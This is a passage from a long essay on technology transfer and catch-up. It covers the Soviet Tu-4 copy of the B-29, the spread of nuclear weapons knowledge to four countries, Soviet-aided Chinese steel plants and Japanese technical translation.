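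Large-scale production came later. According to figures from the Russian State Archive of the Economy, reproduced on the reference site Nuclear Companion, Soviet factories built 17 aircraft in 1948, 161 in 1949 and a peak of 421 in 1951. Flight tests continued through 1949, and crews dealt with overheating engines, runaway propellers and landing gear that failed to extend. Early B-29s had some of the same faults. The Tu-4 entered regular service in 1949, about five years after the B-29 first saw combat, and by 1950 nine regiments were flying it. The Soviets took two years to fly their copy and about twice as long to build a usable bomber force.

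Total output is uncertain. Many accounts give 847, Markov estimated nearly 1,000, and the archive figures add up to 1,296. The Kazan factory's own count of 644 and an estimate of 480 for the Kuibyshev factory already come to more than 1,100, so 847 looks too low to be the total.

### Whether copying saved time

How much time copying saved depends on when Samolet 64 would have been ready, which can only be guessed. According to FAS, Tupolev's bureau had worked out the aircraft's design by August 1944, with a planned range of 6,500 km carrying four tonnes of bombs. Tupolev believed it could beat the B-29 on both range and payload. But by 1945 the project was behind schedule, and the bureau had no suitable bombing and navigation equipment for it. Ingenium reports that the Soviet bomber command did not expect a Soviet-designed heavy bomber in service until the early 1950s. The Tu-4 entered service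 in 1949, so copying saved between one and four years if that forecast was right, though Ingenium gives no source for it.

Part of that saving came from the priority given to the copy rather than from having a B-29. Hundreds of factories worked on the copy under Beria's supervision, and with the same priority Samolet 64 might have flown sooner than anyone forecast. On the other hand, Tupolev's bureau already knew how to design the airframe. It lacked the equipment to go inside, most of which came from suppliers who had never made anything like it. With a working sample, those suppliers could check each part against the original and know that it would fit the parts around it. Copying therefore probably saved time, mainly on equipment, but two or three years is more plausible than four.

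### What exact copying cost and what outlasted the aircraft

Exact copying can keep a laggard working on an old design after the leader has moved to something else. By the time the Tu-4 was in service, the American B-47 jet bomber had been flying for more than a year, and the B-29 soon proved vulnerable to jet fighters in the Korean War. The Tu-4 also lacked the range to reach the United States and return. Tupolev's bureau then spent several years enlarging the design, first as the Tu-80 and then as the Tu-85, but neither went into production.

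Fear of the secret police made the copying more rigid than necessary. The bureau reproduced a repair patch on the fuselage and the exact colour of the interior paint. Kerber recalled that engineers needed a general's permission to use Soviet parachutes. He told Smithsonian magazine that nobody wanted to give Beria's police an excuse to accuse the team of disobeying Stalin.

Tupolev's team copied the B-29 exactly where this avoided arguments and departed from it where Soviet industry had usable parts of its own, such as the engines and cannon. When some suppliers lobbied for their own products, Tupolev could hold them to the Boeing sample without reopening the whole design. It is unclear whether an original design would have been more modern, since Tupolev's own Samolet 64 was also a piston-engined bomber. Boeing also kept refining the B-29, as the B-50, while it developed the jet-powered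 B-47.

The most important gain was probably among Soviet suppliers outside the Tupolev bureau, which had to learn to make new alloys, plastics and electronics to a standard that nobody had previously asked of them. Both Smithsonian magazine and Air & Space Forces Magazine credit the programme with modernising the whole Soviet aircraft industry, although Smithsonian adds that the industry remained technologically inferior. The rocket designer Sergei Korolev later used Tupolev's system of named officials for the Soviet space programme. The Kazan factory switched to the Tu-16 jet bomber in 1953, and the Kuibyshev factory began building the long-range Tu-95 in 1955. The Tu-4 served as an interim weapon, and in October 1951 one made the first Soviet air drop of an atomic bomb.

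The next generation of bombers provides a rough test of whether the industry had become more capable. The Tu-95 first flew in November 1952, seven months after the American B-52, whereas the Tu-4 had flown 4 years 8 months after the B-29. In the Nelson-Phelps model, this looks like a rise in the catch-up rate rather than a single jump towards the frontier. First flights are a crude measure, though, because the Tu-95 was propeller-driven and slower than the B-52. The Soviet Union had also spent heavily on aviation and employed captured German engineers in the meantime, so copying the B-29 explains only part of the improvement.

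### The jet engines Britain sold

The Soviet Union bought its best early jet engines from Britain. In 1946 the British government approved the sale of Rolls-Royce's Nene and the smaller Derwent, and Rolls-Royce delivered several dozen engines without a licence to manufacture them. Soviet factories copied both anyway, producing the Nene as the RD-45.

As with the B-29, the shapes of the Nene's parts were easier to copy than the materials. The turbine blades spin at high speed in hot exhaust gas, so Rolls-Royce used a nickel alloy that stays strong at those temperatures. Chemical analysis reveals the alloy's composition, but it does not fully show how to melt, forge and heat-treat the alloy so that the blade lasts. Soviet metallurgists had to work that out themselves. The same problem later held up Chinese engine makers for much longer.

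Soviet aircraft designers could use the purchased British engines immediately, an advantage over the three interned bombers. The MiG-15 fighter prototype flew with an imported Nene in December 1947, about a year before the first production aircraft flew with a Soviet-made engine, so work on the airframe did not have to wait for the metallurgists. Vladimir Klimov's design bureau then enlarged the combustion chambers and turbine to make the VK-1, which gave about a fifth more thrust than the Nene and powered the improved MiG-15s that fought in Korea.

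## Four recipients of nuclear weapons knowledge

The Soviet Union built its first atomic bomb in the same years as the Tu-4, and Beria supervised both projects. Tupolev's engineers had a finished example to take apart, whereas the physicists had a detailed description of a bomb from spies. Of the other three recipients, Britain had scientists who had worked inside the American project, China had Soviet teachers and equipment, and Libya bought machines and documents from a smuggling network.

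The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945. The Soviet Union followed in August 1949, Britain in October 1952 and China in October 1964. Libya gave up its weapons program in late 2003 without having enriched any uranium.

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which reactors produce, or highly enriched uranium, which requires plants that separate a rare form of uranium from the common one. Making these materials usually takes far more people and money than designing the weapon. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) compared national programmes and interviewed American designers to find out how much of the design work depends on tacit knowledge. MacKenzie reprinted the article in *Knowing Machines* (1996).

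### What Soviet spies supplied

The first important document the spies obtained was a British report. In July 1941 a committee of physicists, code-named MAUD, told the British government that it could build a uranium bomb within a few years. *David Holloway’s Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), with a leading historian of the Soviet programme, traces the report's path. Britain shared it with American scientists, and in October 1941 President Roosevelt told his advisers to explore the idea. That same month a Soviet agent got the report to Moscow, where nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Beria suspected a trap.

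Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942 and put the physicist Igor Kurchatov in charge. Kurchatov read the British report that autumn. He concluded that very good physicists had written it and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought. He could judge this because Soviet physicists had been working on chain reactions since 1939. Two of them, Yulii Khariton and Yakov Zeldovich, had estimated how much uranium a bomb would need before the German invasion stopped their work. Holloway calls the Soviet physics community very strong. A 1995 review of his book in The New York Review of Books was more guarded about nuclear physics, where Soviet researchers had struggled to keep up with Western discoveries.

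Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, supplied the most valuable material. He belonged to the British team at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the bomb, and in June 1945 he handed over a detailed description of the weapon. The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019) reports that another source, Oscar Seborer, passed on design information between 1944 and 1946.

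Soviet intelligence therefore had the description of the bomb a month before the Americans tested it, but the first Soviet test came 49 months after the American one. The lack of a design explains hardly any of that delay.

Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, and a few trusted colleagues received Fuchs's papers in the second half of 1945. They were already working on their own design but decided that copying would be safer. They had reason to be careful, since Stalin and Beria kept a list of the scientists they would arrest if the test failed. The team could not be sure Fuchs's description was reliable, so it checked everything. According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, Khariton later said that the papers had not substantially reduced the experimental work, and that his people "had to do all the same calculations and experiments".

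Some of that repetition came from distrust. If the leader had shared openly and its engineers could have answered questions, the Soviet team could have skipped part of the checking, but it would still have had to learn to manufacture the parts. Khariton first asked for 70 people, and officials wanted to know why he needed so many, but he eventually needed many times that number. In 1948 the project had to bring in an experienced mechanical engineer as his deputy because the scientists knew too little about production.

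Holloway estimates that spying saved the Soviet bomb project months or even years (Carnegie Corporation of New York, 1995). He thinks Soviet physicists could have gone on without it, but more slowly. Kurchatov wrote that the intelligence had provided "very important guidelines for our research". MacKenzie and Spinardi think it mainly let the Soviets try fewer approaches at once and concentrate on plutonium first.

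### Uranium and reactors

The saving was limited because the Soviet Union could not test a plutonium bomb until it had plutonium, which is made from uranium. The crash programme began in August 1945, after Hiroshima. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that the Soviet leadership did not know then where it would get uranium. Central Asia had some undeveloped deposits, and a mine in Czechoslovakia could supply only a little. In 1946 prospectors found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany, and most of the uranium for the early programme came from eastern Europe. The Americans had been able to use ore from the Belgian Congo.

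The first experimental Soviet reactor started in December 1946, four years after the first American one. The reactor that made the plutonium for the bomb started in June 1948, 34 months into the 48-month programme.

Captured uranium also helped the Soviet program. In May 1945 Khariton and a colleague found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town and shipped it to the Soviet Union. Kurchatov estimated that it saved a year on the experimental reactor. If he was right, the find may have helped as much as all the spying, though finishing the reactor a year earlier did not necessarily bring the bomb forward by as much.

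According to official figures, more than 600,000 people were working on the Soviet programme in 1951. About half of them were mining or prospecting for uranium, over 200,000 were in construction, and about 100,000 worked at the weapons laboratory, the enrichment plants and the plutonium centre. The project had employed perhaps 1,000 people in early 1945. The 1951 figures overstate the effort behind the first bomb because they date from two years after the first test.

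MacKenzie and Spinardi say that the Soviet copy of the American bomb took slightly longer than the original. According to the New York Review of Books, the two took about the same time. The Americans needed 45 months from Roosevelt's approval. The Soviets needed 48 months from the start of their crash programme, which followed nearly three years of small-scale research and took place in a country that had just lost some 26 million people.

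### Britain after the McMahon Act

Britain tested its first nuclear weapon 38 months after the Soviet Union. It had started its bomb programme 17 months later, in January 1947, and took 21 months longer to complete it. Yet more than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, several in central roles, so Britain should have been faster if personal contact conveys what documents leave out.

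*What's the context?* (2022), by British government historians, explains that the McMahon Act of August 1946 prohibited the United States from sharing nuclear information even with close allies. The maximum penalty was death, according to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*. The British team had left its written records at Los Alamos by agreement, so its members wrote a manual from memory. Fuchs remembered the most because of his work for the Soviets, and he had also taken papers out of the laboratory.

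According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the manual's authors could clearly list the bomb's components and explain its principle. But twenty-odd people had not seen every part of the work, and the Americans had kept them out of the plutonium factories. They often knew what a finished part should be like without knowing how to make it. They also had to repeat experiments because the numerical results were still in New Mexico.

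The British also departed from the American design. The project's leader, William Penney, reluctantly changed it in September 1950 because his team thought the American way of preparing the weapon was unsafe, and he changed it again in 1951. Stalin had forbidden Tupolev to make such changes. Britain got a bomb that suited its own air force better, but the team was still solving serious problems in the last months before the test.

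Money and priority probably mattered more than any of this. Britain had fewer resources for producing plutonium, and other government bodies were reluctant to release skilled staff. Stalin, by contrast, had told Kurchatov in January 1946 to spare no expense. The first British plans, from 1944, were for fewer than 400 staff for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 there were more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on the weapon alone.

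First-hand experience probably saved Britain some time by leaving its team less to work out. But it did not make up for a later start, a smaller budget and the loss of the records.

According to doc.surf's *Tube Alloys*, cooperation resumed in 1958, after Sputnik and after Britain had demonstrated a two-stage hydrogen bomb. The exchange came too late to speed up Britain's first atomic bomb or its first hydrogen bomb, tested in 1957. It helped with later weapons, because Britain could adapt American designs instead of developing everything itself. By Cohen and Levinthal's reasoning, British designers could learn more from American information in 1958 than in 1946 because they had built working bombs of their own.

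### Soviet help to China

China received a much broader education than Britain or the Soviet Union, but a less detailed description of the bomb. Under a 1955 agreement, the Soviet Union admitted Chinese scientists for study and promised reactors and a cyclotron (a particle accelerator), and China sold it surplus uranium, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Soviet experts trained thousands of Chinese nuclear engineers, handed over design data for a uranium separation plant, and helped China build civilian factories in the same years. In October 1957, according to the Wilson Center, the Soviet government also promised a prototype bomb.

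The Soviet Union never gave China a sample bomb. A Soviet delegation went to Beijing in June 1958 to explain how a nuclear weapon is made, but relations soured that summer. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote that handing over a sample bomb and technical data could wreck the test-ban talks in Geneva (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1959). The last nuclear advisers had left by August 1960. Fuchs seems to have told the Soviets more about the American bomb than they told China about their own.

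Even the advisers who were in China did not always teach. Chinese colleagues remembered the Soviet weapons designers as "mute monks who would read but not speak". When the designers went home, two of them left behind shredded papers that the Chinese could still read and use. This is another example of what Collins calls concealed knowledge, although here the experts' government had formally promised to share it.

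China tested its first bomb four years and two months after the last advisers left, and about nine years after its programme began. MacKenzie and Spinardi found no evidence that China had copied an earlier weapon. Its bomb used uranium, whereas the first Soviet and British bombs used plutonium. The programme involved several hundred thousand people, including tens of thousands of peasants given basic training in finding and refining uranium.

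*Between Aid and Restriction*, a study of Soviet policy, credits Soviet help with giving China a comprehensive nuclear science and technology industry. That seems fair. Losing the prototype did not stop the programme, because by 1960 China had the engineers and plants to continue. Nobody knows how long it would have taken without any Soviet help.

### What Libya bought

Libya started with much less. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI describes Libya's civilian nuclear base as modest, centred on one research reactor that the Soviet Union helped complete in 1981. A foreign expert worked in Libya until 1992 on gas centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. According to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*, Libya still could not make a working centrifuge when he finished.

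Libya's main supplier was Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme who ran a secret sales network. The Los Angeles Times (2008) summarised the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) findings on the deal. Khan first offered centrifuges in 1984, and the Libyans declined because they had neither the people nor the money. They contacted his network again five years later and agreed a purchase in 1991, but a UN embargo left the equipment stuck in Dubai. By 1997 they had 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more. In 2002 they began to receive about 10,000 of a more advanced type. The network also sold them weapon design documents.

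The IAEA concluded that Libya never put uranium into any of the machines. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (2013), Dennis doubts that anyone in Libya could have used a complete weapons plant if Khan had delivered one. He argues that the country would still have depended on its supplier for the skills.

Braut-Hegghammer (2016), in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, argues that personal dictators in weak states lack the institutions to manage a nuclear weapons programme, even one that relies heavily on foreign help. Stalin was a personal dictator too, but he had functioning ministries, factories and research institutes. In Abramovitz's terms, Libya lacked social capability.

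Libya was an incomplete test, however. The embargo delayed its programme by years, most of the advanced centrifuges were due only at the end, and Muammar Gaddafi abandoned the programme for political reasons. A Western official quoted by The Washington Institute called the programme serious. Libya might eventually have enriched uranium, but by the time Gaddafi gave up, it had owned 20 assembled centrifuges for about six years, longer than the whole Soviet crash programme had lasted.

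### The four programmes compared

| Recipient | What it received | Scientists and industry | Money and materials | Years to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Documents from spies, including a detailed description of the bomb | Strong physics; large but war-damaged industry | Highest state priority; uranium scarce at first | 4 from the crash programme; 4 behind the United States |
| Britain | Experience of more than 20 scientists; a manual written from memory | Leading physicists; advanced industry | Limited budget; competition for skilled staff | Nearly 6 from the decision; 7 behind |
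| China | Training, a reactor, a cyclotron, plant data and some design information; no prototype | Few specialists at first, thousands after Soviet training; young industry | Domestic uranium; several hundred thousand people | About 9 from the start; 19 behind |
| Libya | Centrifuges, parts and design documents; one foreign expert | One research centre; few specialists | About $40 million, according to Gaddafi's son; equipment delayed by embargo | No result 12 years after the 1991 purchase |

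The form of help each country received does not predict their order. The Soviet Union, working from documents, beat Britain, which had people with first-hand experience. The priority each country gave the project, its industry and its starting date fit the order better, but four cases with so many differences are not enough to separate these causes.

### Evidence that tacit knowledge matters

MacKenzie and Spinardi begin with how badly planners underestimated the work. Physicists could see the remaining calculations much more easily than the work of making the bomb. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised a friend not to join because designing the bomb would be too easy. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000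 technical staff. The British plan for fewer than 400 people and Khariton's request for 70 were similar underestimates.

The interviews covered the late 1980s, when weapons design was much better documented. American designers by then had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that these left out important physics and did not replace judgement. They considered a prediction pretty good if a test came within 25 percent of it. Dennis reports that the national laboratories need about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good designer, and that even at the height of the Cold War the United States had only about 50 such designers.

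The designers had a motive to say that tacit knowledge mattered, since many opposed a nuclear test ban, which looks riskier if computers cannot replace tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that the minority who supported a ban held the same view, but they accept that experience with sophisticated weapons may not apply to simple ones.

They acknowledge a bigger weakness in their historical evidence. Every later programme seems to have taken longer than the American one, but most had to make their own plutonium or enriched uranium, which may have caused the delay. They therefore decline to estimate how long it takes to design a weapon.

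Two cases help with this problem because materials were less of an obstacle. One is the second weapons laboratory that the United States opened at Livermore in 1952, which had access to all of Los Alamos's documents and to the national stock of nuclear material. Its first two tests failed in 1953, and its first success came in March 1955. But Livermore had deliberately tried designs unlike those of Los Alamos, so its ambition partly explains the failures.

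The other case is Pakistan. American officials said that China gave it the detailed design of a bomb that had already worked, and Dennis cites news reports that China also supplied enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. Pakistan reportedly still needed several years to master the design, and Dennis thinks China's help did little to speed it up. If the reports are accurate, Pakistan is the best evidence that a design and materials together are not enough. The reports deserve some caution because they come from officials and journalists describing a secret programme.

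### Determined states rebuild it

The Soviet Union, France and China all built nuclear weapons without extended personal contact with an earlier design team. MacKenzie and Spinardi also report that every country's first test seems to have worked, and admit that this counts against the view that the knowledge stays with the people who first had it. Dennis, writing in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, calls missing tacit knowledge a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper". A programme without it fails more often early on, costs more and takes longer. He thinks a state is difficult to stop if it has time, resources, civilian nuclear power and the will to make a bomb its priority.

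MacKenzie and Spinardi do not really disagree, since they expected a country to be able to reinvent the bomb. They were concerned with disarmament, and argued that if designers retired without training successors, rebuilding the weapon would resemble inventing it again and take longer than most people assumed. In their 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they allowed that a programme aiming only for a crude weapon might move reasonably quickly.

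Buying modern equipment reduces how much a country must rebuild for itself, but does not remove the need. From the mid-1970s Iraq spent heavily, searched the published literature thoroughly and bought specialised machines from Western companies. It had plenty of computing power and a fairly large technical workforce, but by 1991 it still had neither enough nuclear material nor a settled design. Inspectors blamed a shortage of skilled people, though an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also destroyed the reactor that might have supplied plutonium.

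A country needs no technical skill to learn that a bomb can be built. Before Hiroshima, the Soviet project was small, even though Kurchatov had good intelligence reports. Afterwards, Stalin gave its leaders whatever they asked for. Britain's success in 1952 likewise persuaded the French that countries other than the superpowers could build a bomb.

Rebuilding also leaves a country better prepared for the next weapon. Kurchatov's scientists had no useful intelligence on the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs's reports on it turned out to be misleading, according to The New York Review of Books. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union followed with a different type in 1953 and one similar to the American design in 1955. The Soviet lag was therefore one to three years without spies, compared with four years for the atomic bomb with them. Britain's lag fell from seven years to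 five and China's from nineteen to fifteen.

The shorter lags fit a higher catch-up rate, but there are other reasons for them. All three countries already had reactors or enrichment plants by then, and they knew that a hydrogen bomb was possible, which the Americans had doubted for years. The hydrogen bomb may also depend less on tacit knowledge, because the designers MacKenzie and Spinardi interviewed were more confident that they understood that part of the weapon from theory.

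## Soviet-aided factories in China after 1950

The Soviet advisers who left China's nuclear programme in 1960 were part of a much larger withdrawal. For most of the 1950s, the Soviet Union had helped China build heavy industry almost from nothing under a scheme called the 156 Projects. By the time the two governments fell out, some factories had received both Soviet machines and Soviet teachers, some had only the machines, and some had neither. Economists can compare what happened to these factories over the next forty years, and this comparison is much closer to an experiment than any evidence from the bomb programmes.

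### What the Soviet Union supplied

China and the Soviet Union signed a treaty of alliance in February 1950 and agreed on individual projects between 1952 and 1957. They first discussed 156 projects and settled on 139. Giorcelli and Li (2026), in *Technology Transfer and Early Industrial Development*, put the projects' total value at about 46 percent of China's GDP in 1949. The Soviet Union charged world market prices for the machinery and lent China $300 million, a tenth of what China had asked for.

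Most projects duplicated whole Soviet factories. The Soviet Union supplied blueprints, machinery and equipment, some of it so new that Chinese steelworks got it before some Soviet ones did. Soviet experts surveyed sites, directed construction and then trained staff, for a planned average of three years per plant. Engineers took classes in mathematics, physics and chemistry, technicians learned to operate the machines, and supervisors learned planning, worker management and statistical quality control. Much of the supervisors' course was originally American, because Soviet planners had adopted "scientific management" from the United States in the early 1930s.

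### Fires, floods and slow translators

Almost all the Soviet equipment and experts arrived late. Soviet factories had to make the equipment to order and often lacked the capacity. Giorcelli and Li found records in Soviet archives of 115 accidents that destroyed equipment bound for Chinese steel plants: 48 fires, 30 floods and 37 train derailments. A replacement usually took two or three years. The experts were late for 95 of their 109 planned trips. Some were waiting for the machines they had to learn on, some were dealing with breakdowns at home, and some had translators who needed more time to learn Chinese. In the meantime, China installed old domestic equipment in the new plants so they could start production.

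In July 1960 the Soviet Union abruptly stopped deliveries and withdrew its experts, who took their technical materials with them. A Western embargo lasted until at least 1978, so a plant that had missed its Soviet delivery could not buy a substitute elsewhere.

The plants at Baotou, Tangshan and Taiyuan were all meant to copy the same blast furnace plant in Volgograd. The furnaces for Baotou and Tangshan left the Soviet Union in 1957, but a fire destroyed the one for Taiyuan. A team of experts reached Baotou in 1958 and trained its workers, but had to go home before visiting Tangshan. When the economist Gardner Clark toured the three plants in the early 1960s, Baotou had systematic quality control and made good steel. Tangshan had the modern furnace, but its workers were copying Soviet designs "without thinking" and scrapping an enormous amount of their output. Taiyuan was still using its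 old equipment.

### Forty years of steel output

The steel industry took 45 percent of the investment in the 156 Projects and had 304 plants. By the time of the break, 98 of them had received machinery and training, 91 had received machinery only, and 115 had received nothing. Giorcelli and Li followed all of them from 1949 to 2000, using restricted annual reports in which China's Steel Association recorded each plant's output, inputs, machinery and workforce. In simplified notation, they estimated

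$$\log(\text{output}_{it}) = \alpha_i + \theta_t + \beta_\tau M_i + \gamma_\tau H_i$$

where $M_i$ is 1 if plant $i$ received Soviet machinery, $H_i$ is 1 if it also received Soviet training, and $\tau$ counts the years since the transfer arrived or should have arrived. The term $\alpha_i$ removes permanent differences between plants, and $\theta_t$ removes whatever affected every plant in the same year. That leaves $\beta_\tau$ as the advantage of having machinery over having nothing, and $\gamma_\tau$ as what training added to machinery.

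This is a crude measure of know-how, since it records only whether experts came and taught. Nine plants were still in training when the experts left, but Giorcelli and Li count them as trained because they had completed at least 32 of the planned 36 months. No plant received training without machinery, so the study can't show the value of training alone. Giorcelli and Li also count blueprints as part of the machinery transfer, so they can't separate the value of documents from that of hardware.

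The table converts their estimates for output into percentages. An asterisk marks a figure that is not statistically different from zero at the 5 percent level.

| Years after the transfer | Machinery only, compared with no transfer | Machinery and training, compared with machinery only |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +4%* | +8% |
| 7 | +12% | +8% |
| 16 | +11% | +12% |
| 20 | +6%* | +19% |
| 30 | +1%* | +34% |
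| 40 | +1%* | +49% |

Productivity, meaning steel output for given amounts of labour, capital, coke and iron, followed the same pattern. Machinery alone raised it by 7 percent at the peak. Training added 7.6 percent after two years and 46 percent after forty. The three groups used similar numbers of workers and quantities of coke and iron throughout, so the trained plants got more steel from the same inputs.

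The effect of machinery alone passed 10 percent in the sixth year, stayed above that until the sixteenth, and then faded. Giorcelli and Li call this effect short-lived, but it lasted for most of the machines' working life, which they put at about 20 years. The effect of training kept growing after those machines were obsolete. Spread over four decades, it amounts to about one percentage point of extra growth a year from roughly three years of teaching. In the Nelson-Phelps model, the machinery looks like a single jump in the laggard's level of technology that later wears off, while the training looks like a rise in its catch-up rate. These comparisons are among Chinese plants, so they don't show how far any of them lagged behind the best foreign steelworks.

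Giorcelli and Li had no figures from the early decades for the other industries, but they could check all 139 projects using a 1985 survey and yearly data from 1998 to 2013. Firms that had received only machinery did no better than firms that had received nothing. Trained firms had 41 percent more value added than machinery-only firms in 1985 and 52 percent more in the later period.

### Why the training lasted

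The early gains came from running the same machines better. Soviet experts taught a sampling method that cut the time to check the chemistry of molten iron from 50 minutes to two, so workers could correct a batch while still making it. Compared with plants that received only machinery, plants that also received training scrapped about 7 percent less steel after five years and 16 percent less after twenty. They also did more planned maintenance and lost fewer hours to breakdowns.

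The Soviet equipment was out of date by the late 1960s, so better operation of it can't explain why the gap kept widening. Steelmakers abroad had moved to the basic oxygen process, which blows oxygen through molten iron to remove carbon, and then to continuous casting, which turns molten steel directly into semi-finished pieces instead of ingots. Twenty years after the transfer, trained plants were 65 percentage points more likely than machinery-only plants to use oxygen converters and 78 points more likely to use continuous casting. Machinery-only plants were no more likely to use either than plants that had received nothing.

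China was then almost closed to foreign technology, so the trained plants had to develop much of their technology themselves. The Soviet training had encouraged them to set up research laboratories. They also opened their own schools for technicians, which helped during the Cultural Revolution, when most advanced education stopped. They could pay for upgrades out of the small share of profits the state let them keep. Giorcelli and Li estimate that six years of these profits would have covered a major upgrade. After 1978, trained plants bought about 20 percent more Western equipment to complement what they had, bought less to replace it, and exported 34 percent more steel to the West.

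Cohen and Levinthal's theory predicts this result, since a plant with its own laboratory and engineers can keep learning after its teachers leave. The result is weaker evidence about tacit knowledge, because much of what the experts taught, such as sampling schedules, maintenance routines and basic chemistry, could be written down. A plant with good manuals and enough educated staff might have learned some of it without visiting experts, but few Chinese plants had such staff.

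### Suppliers and neighbours

The steel clusters also contained 684 supporting plants ineligible for Soviet help. Those linked to a machinery-only plant produced about 10 percent more than those linked to a plant that had received nothing, but were no more productive. Those linked to a trained plant produced another 20 percent more and were 19 percent more productive. Giorcelli and Li think this happened because trained plants ran courses for the staff of related plants. They inferred the links from national input-output tables, which China began compiling only in 1987, so they do not know which plants worked together in the 1960s.

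The surrounding counties did much worse in the long run. In *Industrial clusters in the long run*, Heblich, Seror and colleagues (2026) compared counties that hosted these factories with similar counties that didn't. The host counties were 80 percent more productive in 1982 but 20 percent less productive by 2010. Their local firms innovated little and charged high markups. Heblich and colleagues blame specialisation, which kept knowledge from spreading to other industries and discouraged people from starting businesses.

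The two studies are compatible because Giorcelli and Li compare Soviet-aided places with one another, while Heblich and colleagues compare them with places that had no project. A trained plant could outperform an untrained one for decades while the county around each declined. A transfer may therefore close a gap in one industry without bringing the wider economy closer to the frontier.

### Were the plants comparable?

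The steel study's findings depend on whether chance decided which plants got what. There is good historical evidence that it did. Each shipment was meant for a copy of one particular Soviet plant, the experts had learned to run specific machines, and their translators had learned the vocabulary of a specific project. Chinese officials therefore could not easily send late deliveries to the most promising sites. In the five years before the transfers, output in the three groups of plants moved in parallel, and the groups were also alike in workforce, distance from coal and planned Soviet investment. When Giorcelli and Li used only the differences that accidents and travel delays could explain, the estimated effect of training after forty years was 47 percent, almost the same as before. Leaving out Manchuria, where some plants stood on the sites of Japanese factories, also made little difference.

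The published comparison of the groups gives the average plant's yearly output as just over 600 million tons, which is impossible for a single steel plant, so the unit must be wrong. The percentage effects don't depend on the unit. Output varied little within each group, by 3 or 4 percent of the average, although the plants were copies of 14 different Soviet ones. Giorcelli and Li suggest this is because all the plants were still using the same Chinese equipment.

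Central planning is a more serious reason for doubt, because the state judged managers mainly on tonnage. They therefore had a motive to overstate output and to produce steel nobody could use. Exaggeration would create a false result only if trained plants exaggerated more than the others. Giorcelli and Li compared the annual reports with the daily records of 98 plants and found differences of no more than 1 percent. This makes later tampering unlikely, but the same plants kept both sets of figures and could have miscounted in both.

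The evidence on quality is more reassuring. When Giorcelli and Li left out steel that plants scrapped or customers rejected, the estimated benefit of training rose. Western buyers, who had no Chinese production targets to meet, also bought more steel from the trained plants. After 1960, the Chinese government wanted to show it could manage without Soviet technology, so it had more reason to understate the value of Soviet help than to inflate it.

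Planning may also have widened the gap between plants by keeping trained staff where they were. All 304 plants were still operating under state ownership in 2000, and there is little sign that Soviet-trained staff moved between them. In a market economy, a plant with good furnaces but poor engineers could have hired trained engineers from a competitor, and know-how would probably have spread faster.

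### Recipients with a stronger start

China had very few people who could have taught themselves to use the machines. In 1957, fewer than 35 percent of the engineering and technical staff in its factories had any education beyond technical middle school. Giorcelli and Li acknowledge that small improvements could produce large gains because China started from such a low base. By contrast, the Soviet engineers who copied the B-29 without teachers from Boeing had designed large aircraft before and could work out much of what they needed.

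Italy in the 1950s is a useful comparison because it already had an established manufacturing industry. Under the Marshall Plan, the United States took Italian managers on training trips to American firms and helped other companies obtain modern American machines. Giorcelli (2019) studied this programme, which ran from 1952 to 1958, in *The Long-Term Effects of Management and Technology Transfers*. As she pointed out in ProMarket, firms that adopt better management are usually more productive already, so comparing them with firms that don't would exaggerate the benefit. She largely avoided this problem by comparing participants with firms that had wanted to take part but were excluded by an unexpected budget cut.

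Italian firms that sent managers to the United States performed better for at least fifteen years after the programme. Firms that received machines also improved, but their gains levelled off. Training and machines had a larger effect together than separately. Unlike the Chinese study, the Italian study includes firms that received training without new machines, and its results suggest that training helps even without them. But firms chose which kind of help to apply for, so the comparison between training and machines is less reliable than the comparison with excluded firms.

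Machines alone appear to have done more lasting good in Italy than in China, but the Italian gains may not have had time to fade. Chinese plants that received only machinery also still had most of their advantage after fifteen years and lost it later. The difference therefore does not necessarily show that Italian firms knew better how to use the machines. Both countries were also well behind their teachers. A recipient that already trains its own engineers and runs its own laboratories would probably gain less from general instruction and more from the particular details it has not yet worked out.

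## Korean and Japanese industrial catch-up

In the 1870s Japan had hardly any engineers and almost no technical books in Japanese to train them with. Manufactured goods made up about a quarter of its exports until 1883. By 1896 the share had risen to around 60 percent, where it stayed until the Second World War. In *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025) attribute much of this change to a government campaign to make Western technical knowledge available in Japanese.

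### Technical books in Japanese

Juhász and colleagues counted the technical books in library catalogues for 33 languages. In 1870, 84 percent of these books were in English, French, German or Italian. Someone who read only Arabic had 71, and people who read only Japanese were in a similar position. Between 1500 and 1860, translators put just eight Western technical books into Japanese.

Translators first had to agree on Japanese words for things like steam engines. A government institute published a small English-Japanese dictionary in 1862 and a much larger one, with more technical terms, in 1871. Translators built the new words from Chinese characters that literate Japanese already knew. The telegraph became *denshin*, "electric message", which is easier to remember than an imitation of a foreign sound. Private publishers had little reason to pay for translations that competitors could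 paraphrase, and at least 74 percent of the people who translated technical books between 1870 and 1885 worked for the government. The number of technical books in Japan's national library rose from 706 in 1880 to 2,823 in 1890. English and French were the only European languages that had had more than that in 1870.

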